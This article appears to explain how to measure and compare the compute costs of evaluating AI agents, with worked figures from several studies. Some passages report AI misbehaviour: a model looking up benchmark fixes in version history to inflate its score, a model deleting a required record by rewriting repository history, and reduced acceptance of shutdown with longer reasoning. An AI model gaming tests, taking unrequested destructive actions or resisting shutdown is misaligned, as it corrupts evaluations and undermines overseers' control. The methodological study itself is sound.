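where the $p$s are prices and the $n$s are the numbers of ordinary input tokens, tokens stored in the cache, tokens read from it, and output tokens. To let others recalculate a result, the log for each request should contain:

- the exact model, the provider and the date
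- all four token counts, with reasoning tokens included in the output
- the type of service, such as batch or fast mode, and how long the cache lasts
- the start and end times, and the number of the turn and of the attempt
- tool calls, machine time and any other charges

Token counts are needed for each request, not just for the whole run, because whether Haiku's higher rate applies depends on the length of each prompt. GPT-6 Astra has a similar threshold at 272,000 tokens. Anthropic returns the counts with every response, so collecting them takes little work.

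Evaluators also need to state which rates they applied. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), which tests long-lived agents, reports its costs twice, once with every input token at the full rate and once with the cache discount. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes caching fees and discounts in its agents' costs because they make up a substantial part of the bill, but it assumes no caching for the models that grade the agents. Both choices are reasonable, but adding the agent and grading costs together would combine one figure that accounts for caching with one that doesn't.

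Even complete logs record only the work the agent did. You can't tell from them what another model would have cost, because it might have taken half as many turns. Logged costs also depend on how the test presents its tasks. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model a whole book and asks all the questions at once. In a test of this kind, Kapoor and colleagues paid $99.80 for GPT-4 to read the novels in full and $52.80 when it received only a few relevant passages, with almost equal accuracy. But readers normally ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, Kapoor and colleagues estimate $1.12 for the full text and $0.05 for the passages, so using the full text costs about 22 times as much, rather than about twice as much.

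Arena found that in real use, people stay longer with agents they like, and the growing history makes each later task more expensive. Averaging cost over all tasks would have penalized popular agents, so Arena counts at most the first three tasks in a session.

### Upfront and per-task costs

A technique that needs adaptation compute has an upfront cost $F$ as well as a cost $c$ for each task. As in the earlier fine-tuning example, the outlay on $n$ tasks is

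$$\text{total} = F + n \times c.$$

Suppose one technique costs $600 upfront and $1 a task, and another costs nothing upfront and $4 a task. If they solve the same share of tasks, each has cost $800 in total after 200 tasks, and the first is cheaper from then on. The break-even point is the difference in upfront cost divided by the saving per task, here $600 / $3 = 200 tasks.

The tester has to choose $n$ to place such a technique on a performance–cost curve. Spreading the $600 over a benchmark of 100 tasks brings the cost to $7 per task, which looks worse than $4 only because the benchmark is small. If the tester reports $F$ and $c$ separately, readers can calculate the cost per task for the number of tasks they expect to have.

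Kapoor and colleagues measured this tradeoff on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages. They modified DSPy, a program that automatically finds examples to put in a prompt, to look for prompts that were short as well as accurate. With GPT-3.5, this search cost $2.71 and cut the cost per 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17 without lowering accuracy. Compared with DSPy's simplest method, which cost $0.03 to set up, the modified search recovered its extra upfront cost after about 1,275 questions. DSPy's more thorough search had almost the same upfront cost as the modified one, so by the same calculation the modified search breaks even with it after about nine questions.

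### Costs that evaluators often leave out

The HotPotQA figures include the cost of computation but not of the researchers' time. At $75 an hour, $2.71 pays for about two minutes of work. If the modified search took one extra hour to set up, the break-even point against DSPy's simplest method would rise from about 1,275 questions to about 37,000.

Failed tuning attempts also belong in the upfront cost. In the $600 example, suppose the developer fine-tuned the model five times at $600 each, with only the fifth version working, and spent 20 hours at $75 an hour. The upfront cost is $4,500, and the technique needs 1,500 tasks to break even instead of 200. Anyone who can copy the finished version avoids most of this expense, so a paper should give the cost of the final version and the cost of finding it separately.

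Cost figures can also leave out failed runs. When Kapoor and colleagues ran LATS on an older version of GPT-3.5, it was still running on one problem after five hours. They counted the problem as a failure but disclosed that they had left its time and cost out of the results. A run that never stops is one of the most important costs for whoever pays for the agent.

Grading an agent's answers with a model can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face, running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $8,000. Grading the results costs $1,320 with the smaller model o3-mini, but would cost about $16,600 with o1. If the judge only produces the final score, its cost belongs to the test, since users of the agent won't pay it. If the agent receives the judge's verdicts while it works, the judge is part of the technique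 and its cost should be included. McFadyen and colleagues exclude all judge tokens from their cost axis, even those behind the feedback that agents received on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Someone who wanted the same results in practice would have to pay for a reliable judge, which may not exist.

Leaving out a cost that is the same for every agent can still distort a comparison. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, the scaffold's supporting calls add roughly the same number of tokens for each of the eight agents. Omitting them doesn't change which agent is cheapest, but it changes the ratios between the agents' costs. If two agents cost $1 and $2 before supporting calls, and those calls add $1 to each, omitting them makes the second agent look twice as expensive as the first when it costs only 50% more.

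Tools add charges that token counts don't include. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, which is as much as reading 50,000 cached tokens on Opus 5.5. It also bills the search results as input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list sets a five-minute minimum charge for each session in which an agent runs code on OpenAI's machines. A technique that opens many short sessions can therefore incur charges for far more machine time than it uses.

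Experiments can be the largest expense that a cost measure leaves out. METR's review recommends counting them as expenditure, so the cost of an agent that tunes a program should include every trial run. On MLE-Bench, where agents train models for 75 data-science competitions, a full pass takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). At $1.50 an hour that is $2,700, about half of the roughly $5,500 that Hugging Face estimates for one pass with OpenAI's o1-preview. If cost were measured only in tokens, an agent that trained models for the full 24 hours on every competition would appear to cost the same as one that wrote the same amount of text and never used the GPU.

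## What extra compute buys while the agent is working

The agent that repaired the online shop needed 640,000 tokens because its first two ideas were wrong, and its larger budget let it keep working. An agent can also use extra tokens to summarize old work once its history grows too long, or to submit another answer after a wrong one. The tester can use them to start several fresh runs and choose among the results. How much each method helps depends on the task, especially on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

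### Longer runs and summarized histories

Some tasks take a minimum amount of work. An agent can't find a fault in a file it hasn't read, and an attacker may have to break into one machine to reach the next. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that token use rose with the time a skilled person would need. The fitted curve is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough estimates of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are loose illustrations at best, because they rise much faster than the fitted curve. From a minute to an hour, task length grows 60-fold but the token estimate grows roughly a thousandfold. On AISI's own cybersecurity suite, agents solved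 about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

A history that long doesn't fit into a model's context, so the scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used replaced older turns with a summary, a technique called compaction. In the shop, a summary might record that the payment code is fine but leave out the log lines showing that every double charge happened near midnight. The agent could still recover those lines, because the logs and its own edits remain on disk, but rereading them takes more tokens. On a question with no files or tools, the agent has only the summary.

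An agent can also use extra tokens within each step. Many providers offer a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. McFadyen and colleagues used high settings throughout and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

After a wrong answer, the agent can try again in the same run, where it still sees what it has tried. In a fresh run, it has to read the code again and may repeat old mistakes, but it doesn't start with the theory that led to its wrong answer.

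Suppose each fresh attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, ten attempts give $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

A tester can't predict how much repeated attempts will add from the average single-attempt score alone, because $p$ differs from task to task. Suppose that $p = 0.2$ on half the tasks and $p = 0$ on the other half. A single attempt scores 10% on average. Ten attempts solve about 89% of the first half and none of the second, for a total of 45%, and no number of attempts can bring the total above 50%. A benchmark with $p = 0.1$ on every task has the same single-attempt score, but ten attempts there would give 65% and a hundred would give almost 100%.

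To estimate pass@k, a tester makes $N$ attempts at a task and counts the $C$ correct ones. Putting $C/N$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard estimator is instead the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten attempts, 196 of the 252 possible groups of five contain at least one success, so pass@5 is about 78%. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, would give 67%.

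### Choosing an answer when nobody can check it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of repeated attempts. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On programming-contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised the small model Gemma-2B's score from 0.02% to 7.1%. The eight Pythia models, which had less code in their training data, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts each, so their $p$ was zero or too small to detect.

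These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a person or program still has to identify the correct one. Automatic tests can do this for software, but imperfectly. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In the contest dataset, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. With enough attempts, a model can pass such tests partly by luck.

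Mathematics word problems had no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by ratings from a separate model, and by a combination of the two. With Llama-3-8B on the MATH dataset, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The selection method that improved most chose a correct answer for 40.5% of problems at 100 attempts and 41.4% at 10,000.

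Voting levels off because more votes only make the most common answer more certain to win. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct answer, but with enough attempts the wrong answer will almost always win the vote. If the percentages were reversed, voting over enough attempts would raise a 40% success rate to nearly 100%. As votes are added, the score therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

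*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy converges to a limit set by how the model distributes its answers. Weighting each vote by a rating doesn't remove that limit, but it raises it if the rater scores correct answers higher on average.

### How much a larger budget added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured longer runs, resubmission and parallel attempts in one experiment. They tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with five runs per task with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. They also reused AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. The first tested ten models on 71 short tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The second, The Last Ones, tested five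 models with up to 100 million tokens per run.

Their main comparison is between each benchmark's usual budget and their own cap. Where published budgets cover a range, they start from the upper end. The gains are averages over the six models, with both feedback conditions combined:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
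| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget. Terminal-Bench's figure in the "Gain" column is small, but its cap is only 37% above the usual budget. Per tenfold increase, its score rose faster than the score on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on the short cybersecurity tasks. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens.

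The FrontierMath result is the least certain. Each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points means each model solved about 1.4 more tasks on average. Gains also varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The tasks are public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of them in training.

AISI's blog post about this work gives a different impression of software engineering, reporting that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The blog post and the paper cover different parts of the same curves. On SWE-Bench Pro, improvement between 1 and 10 million tokens doesn't count toward the paper's 0.3 points, because published budgets already run from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the paper starts at 7.3 million tokens, which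 corresponds to the longest time limit of any task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the lower end of the converted range is 932,000 tokens, close to the blog post's starting point of 1 million.

So a tester who allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would gain little by raising the limit to 30 million, but one who stops at 1 million could gain a good deal by allowing more. AISI doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. A score of 50% would rise to 62.5% in the first case and 75% in the second.

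All the paper's results on the five main benchmarks come from one simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. McFadyen and colleagues chose it to give a lower bound on what simple methods achieve. They say one possible reason for the flat HealthBench curve is that the scaffold doesn't suit the benchmark well.

### Resubmission and feedback

After each answer that didn't end the run, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine it or try something substantially different. In one condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

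Allowing further submissions raised the share of runs with a correct answer on every benchmark, by between 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. A run counts as correct here if any of its answers is correct, so the gains without feedback are larger than a user would get without a way to recognize the right answer.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks. Agents kept finding correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam for about a dozen submissions, but on FrontierMath and HealthBench they made 90% of their gains within three.

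This also explains why resubmission added 14 points on HealthBench while a much larger token budget added almost nothing. HealthBench answers are short, and the useful second and third submissions fit within the usual 16,000-token budget.

Outside a test, such feedback is rarely available for expert questions. Without it, the extra budget on Humanity's Last Exam added 8.3 points instead of 15.5. According to AISI, compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

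A smaller experiment in *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models find software vulnerabilities, compares the effects of feedback and reasoning effort. With feedback, GLM-5.1 passed 25% of its trials at low effort and 38% at high effort. Without feedback, it passed 7% at low effort and 18% at high effort. Low effort with feedback did better than high effort without it, although each figure comes from only 60 trials.

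### One deep run or several shallow ones

A fixed budget can pay for one long run or several shorter ones. The five runs at the shop's fault, which passed after 0.4, 1.2, 3 and 8 million tokens or not at all, show the tradeoff. Suppose the tester has 10 million tokens to divide:

| Division of 10 million tokens | Success rate of each run | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10 million | 80% | 80% |
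| 2 runs of 5 million | 60% | 84% |
| 5 runs of 2 million | 40% | 92% |
| 10 runs of 1 million | 20% | 89% |
| 33 runs of 0.3 million | 0% | 0% |

Splitting the budget into several runs helps at first because a new run may find a shorter route to the fix. If it is split too many ways, no run is long enough to finish. With a smaller total budget, a single long run does better. One run of 3 million tokens has a 60% chance of success, while three runs of 1 million tokens together have a 49% chance.

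McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison by cutting their long runs off at a tenth of the cap and calculating pass@10:

| Benchmark | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
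| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

Exam and medical questions need little preparation, so ten short attempts soon do better than one long one. Software and mathematics tasks need more tokens per attempt. Even at the full cap, some of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on FrontierMath, and Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench.

Pass@10 assumes that somebody always picks the right answer from the ten, which is a particular weakness for medical advice. The HealthBench comparison has other problems. McFadyen and colleagues turned its partial scores into passes and failures by setting the pass mark at the median score, so a single run passes about half the time by construction. A noisy grader also gets ten chances to put a mediocre answer above that mark, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that grading errors can't explain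 the gain.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell when a long run stops being better than a fresh start. They gave four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly. Because raw scores aren't comparable across such problems, they used Elo ratings, which depend only on which of two solutions is better. A 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost.

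Fresh starts have a predictable rate of improvement on this scale. Suppose one side makes $n$ independent attempts and the other makes $m$. Any of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side has it are $n$ to $m$, which corresponds to a lead of

$$400\log_{10}(n/m).$$

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any problem. An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens is benefiting from its earlier work in the run. If it gains less, the tester would do better to start a new attempt.

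Several agents beat this rate at small budgets, but with all the problems combined, every agent had fallen below it by the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues say the slowdown comes after the first few compactions and consider handling long histories a significant problem. The timing alone doesn't show that summaries cause the slowdown, because agents also run out of easy improvements. But at least one problem still had room for improvement, since the best human contestants kept improving on it for days after the agents had leveled off.

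On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used the slowdown point to decide how to divide 100 million tokens. Three sessions finished 264 Elo points ahead of one long session and 355 ahead of ten short ones. By the Elo formula, the three-session result would win about 82% of comparisons with the one-session result and 89% with the ten-session result.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models scored higher than older ones at large budgets on nearly every benchmark McFadyen and colleagues used. They divide this progress into three parts. A task is within a model's *reach* if at least two of its runs solve it. *Reliability* is the share of runs that solve a task within reach, and *efficiency* is the number of output tokens it takes to solve one. They fitted a regression for each part, and the coefficients convert into an estimated change from the oldest model tested to the newest,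 on tasks of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

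The newer models improved in reach on every benchmark and in reliability on all but one, while token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cybersecurity tasks, their reach grew most on the harder tasks. If an older model solved a task in one run out of five and a newer one solves it in four out of five, a user needs fewer repeated attempts, which would help explain why parallel runs added less for the newer models.

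The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because each model solved a different set of tasks. On the 27 cybersecurity tasks that every model could solve, the estimated saving falls from 75% to 60%. The averages also don't show that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, roughly 10% to 30% depending on the benchmark, according to AISI.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

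Best-so-far curves can't show whether extra thinking makes an agent's final answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to test this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or code, and had to say how many fruits it had. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and about 80% with the code.

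In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but when Opus 4 reasoned longer, it put more weight on sleep and stress, which were less informative. Giving the model a few examples of students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked models to think for a given number of tokens, and they also collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 on counting questions with five distractions. But it doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. The first method is closer to a real experiment, and its results were more mixed. For example, OpenAI's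 o3 improved with more reasoning when the distraction was code.

The models in that study are now old, and Gema and colleagues built the tasks to expose this weakness. Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. It did change the results of one safety test, which asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly. A safety evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

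Later work has looked for the same effect in ordinary tests. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that makes answers less accurate. Accuracy can fall when a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it, which *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found to be associated with longer reasoning. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models ended with accuracy 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest level measured during their reasoning. Those gaps probably overstate the harm, since the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by luck.

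The evidence that higher reasoning effort helps agents is mixed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents in a shared workspace, found more benefit. High effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7. Kimi did especially badly on tasks that required it to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it. On those it could otherwise solve, its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. It wrote 26% more text at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace that contained the problem.

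Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks and compared results on individual tasks as well as totals. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh" effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed at "high" and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This is only weak evidence that the extra effort hurt, because each task had one run per setting. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to eight would happen by chance more than half the time. On another benchmark, where Sun and colleagues analyzed four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

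The added cost of extra reasoning is clearer than the harm. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of model calls nearly doubled, and each call had to process a growing history again. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna also cost more than four times as much as at low effort, because it needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

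Some of the extra effort went into checking, which didn't always help. On a task to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record the test required it to keep. That run failed, although a run at lower effort had passed. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest. The comparison isn't quite even, because the stepwise method gets several attempts and a reliable check.

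Higher effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the code's version history can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%.

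## Comparing elicitation techniques at the same budget

An evaluator with $20 to spend on each task has to choose among a long run, ten fresh attempts, a higher reasoning setting, fine-tuning the model and building a better scaffold. Performance–cost curves from separate studies don't help much with this choice, because the studies differ in their models, tasks and units.

### How to run the comparison

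The tester varies only the technique and keeps the model, tasks, tools, grading and unit of cost the same. They run each technique at the same series of budgets and plot all the curves on one chart.

Suppose the tester has 100 faults like the shop's double charge. One technique starts fresh attempts until the checks pass, and another makes a single long run in a scaffold that keeps better notes. The third fine-tunes the model beforehand for $600, or $6 per task over the 100 tasks. The scores here are made up:

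| Budget per task | Fresh attempts | Long run with notes | Fine-tuned model | Cost frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 35% | 20% | not possible | 35% |
| $5 | 48% | 50% | not possible | 50% |
| $10 | 55% | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| $20 | 60% | 72% | 78% | 78% |

The cost frontier is the best performance that any tested technique reaches at each budget. Here the best technique changes twice, so "fresh attempts are better than a long run" is true at $2 but false at $10. Such a claim needs to specify a budget, unless the curves don't cross in the range of interest. It may also need to specify the number of tasks, since fine-tuning would cost only $0.60 per task if there were 1,000 faults to fix.

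*ContextRender* (2026), which compares ways of choosing which parts of its own history an agent sees, comes close to this design. It gives every system the same prompt, tools and execution limits, and prices all tokens from one standard list. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a dollar cap on each security agent's run without telling the agent, then uses the same runs to find the success rate at every lower cost.

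Workflows with the same step limit can use different amounts of compute. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single-agent and multi-agent workflows under shared step limits, and they made different numbers of model calls and used different numbers of tokens. A fair comparison also needs matching tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but only because the single-agent tasks included the type that used the most tokens.

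When the costs differ, a comparison can sometimes still show whether a technique helps. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for judging systems of several communicating agents, gives the conditions. The tester can conclude that the technique helps if it outscores a baseline that spent at least as much, and that it doesn't help if a baseline that spent no more scored at least as well. If the baseline spent less and scored lower, the tester can't tell whether the technique or the extra spending raised the score.

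One of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined illustrates the rule. Five copies of a model each answered a question, then debated and voted. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, debate scored 71.5% and a single answer 67.0%, so debate appeared to add 4.5 points. But a vote on the five initial answers, without any debate, scored 74.7%. That vote must use less compute than the debate, because the debate starts with the same five answers.

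Across the studies in his audit, 123 multi-agent results beat a single answer, but 53 of those did not beat a vote over several answers. The nine studies were hand-picked, and six of them are skeptical audits, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often multi-agent systems fail in general.

### A crossing in real data

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems at equal budgets for reasoning tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, a single agent and a sequential system (several model calls in a row) scored as follows:

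| Requested reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The claim in the paper's title holds for this model at budgets of 1,000 tokens and above, but not at 100. The result at 100 is doubtful because the sequential system produced 527 visible words per question and the single agent only 138, despite their equal reasoning budgets. The paper matched the requested budgets because it found the counts of tokens actually used too unreliable.

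### Five techniques on one security agent

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) measured how much someone could improve a security agent with a small amount of compute and no outside help. The agent combined Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly released 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, with an existing scaffold. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string, so a correct answer is easy to recognize.

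Wei and colleagues' main benchmark, InterCode CTF, has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. They removed ten that were unsolvable, mostly because a server no longer existed, and divided the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks. They also tried repeated attempts and longer runs on two harder benchmarks with 200 and 40 tasks. Both techniques raised scores there too, but the gains shrank as the number of attempts or rounds grew.

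The comparison at a fixed budget covers only the 36 test tasks. The budget was 8 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU, which cost less than $36. In the table, a round is one action by the agent and the response to it:

| Technique | What changes | When the compute is spent | Attempts per task within 8 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts again after a failure | Run time | 33 |
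| Longer runs | Each attempt may last 50 rounds instead of 20 | Run time | 5 |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model revises the task prompt | Run time | 15 |
| Self-training | The developer fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs | Mostly adaptation | 3 |
| Workflow refinement | The model proposes new workflows, and the best on the development tasks wins | Mostly adaptation | 3 |

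The baseline, a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, solved 58% of the test tasks. With 8 GPU-hours and fresh attempts allowed, prompt refinement did best. It beat plain repetition with fewer than half as many attempts, presumably because each new attempt started with advice drawn from the last failure. The best result was a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline, which is a success rate of at least 81%, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

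Part of this gain comes from comparing many attempts with one. Comparing prompt refinement with repeated attempts is fairer because both had the same 8-hour budget. The compute needed for repeated attempts also depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. One pass over all 36 tasks takes about 1.12 GPU-hours, so 8 hours would allow only seven passes. Wei and colleagues reach 33 passes by skipping tasks that the agent has already solved.

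The techniques rank differently if the agent gets only one attempt at each task, which rules out repeated attempts and prompt refinement. Longer runs stop helping at 40 rounds, which take 2.53 GPU-hours. Workflow refinement needs about 2 GPU-hours for each iteration and another 1.33 for the test tasks, so longer runs are the only technique that fits a budget below roughly 3.4 GPU-hours.

Self-training needs a budget of at least 7.1 hours, of which collecting successful runs takes 1.68, fine-tuning 4.30 and the test tasks 1.12. Adaptation (the first two steps) therefore takes 84% of the compute. A test set of only 36 tasks is unfavorable to a technique that uses so much compute upfront.

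Self-training also produced performance curves that crossed. After five passes over only 33 successful runs, the model beat the original at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, it did better than before with a single attempt at the development tasks but worse with many attempts. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to less variety in its answers, since repeating nearly the same attempt adds little.

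### When the agent can start over

Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if the agent's actions leave changes that nobody can undo. Their example is a login page that locks the account after several failed attempts. In a non-stateful environment, the agent can restore the starting conditions or work on identical copies. They conclude that techniques that use compute at run time are the main risk at small budgets, mostly in non-stateful environments.

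The conclusion is plausible, but it follows largely from how the paper set up the comparison. For the stateful case, it allowed one attempt at each of the same 36 tasks, all of which can be restarted. This measures what an agent loses without further attempts, but not how it would do in an environment that reacts to its failures, where an early mistake could make everything afterwards harder.

McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently. In their study, a task is stateful if files and programs persist from turn to turn within a run, but every new run starts from a clean copy. The shop's code is stateful in this sense because the agent's edits remain until the run ends, but it is non-stateful in Wei's sense because the tester can copy the original code again.

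Both papers report that parallel or repeated attempts help less on stateful tasks, but for different reasons. In Wei's case, the agent cannot make a second attempt. The AISI study allows more attempts, but on long software tasks the agent often gains about as much from using the same number of tokens in a single run.

### Simple retries against elaborate coding agents

*AI Agents That Matter* is the best-known comparison of scaffolds, but it is now dated because its models are from 2023 and 2024. It tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before trying again, LDB adds a debugging step, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

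Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three simple strategies. "Retry" asks the same model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same with gradually more randomness. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. Apart from escalation, all the agents in this table use GPT-4, and the costs are averages for the whole benchmark:

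| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched LDB's score at 39% of the cost. LATS, by far the most expensive, scored lower than a single answer from GPT-4. The elaborate agents could also run example tests, so the retry strategies had no advantage in feedback.

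Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixtures of agents on their frontier. Sending a random 24% of the problems to escalation and the rest to warming would cost $1.93 on average and solve about 91.2%, more than a single GPT-4 answer solves at the same price, so they leave the single answer off the frontier. This reasoning suits a company that has many tasks and budgets for the average cost per task, but it doesn't work when each task has a hard limit, because a problem sent to warming may cost more than the limit.

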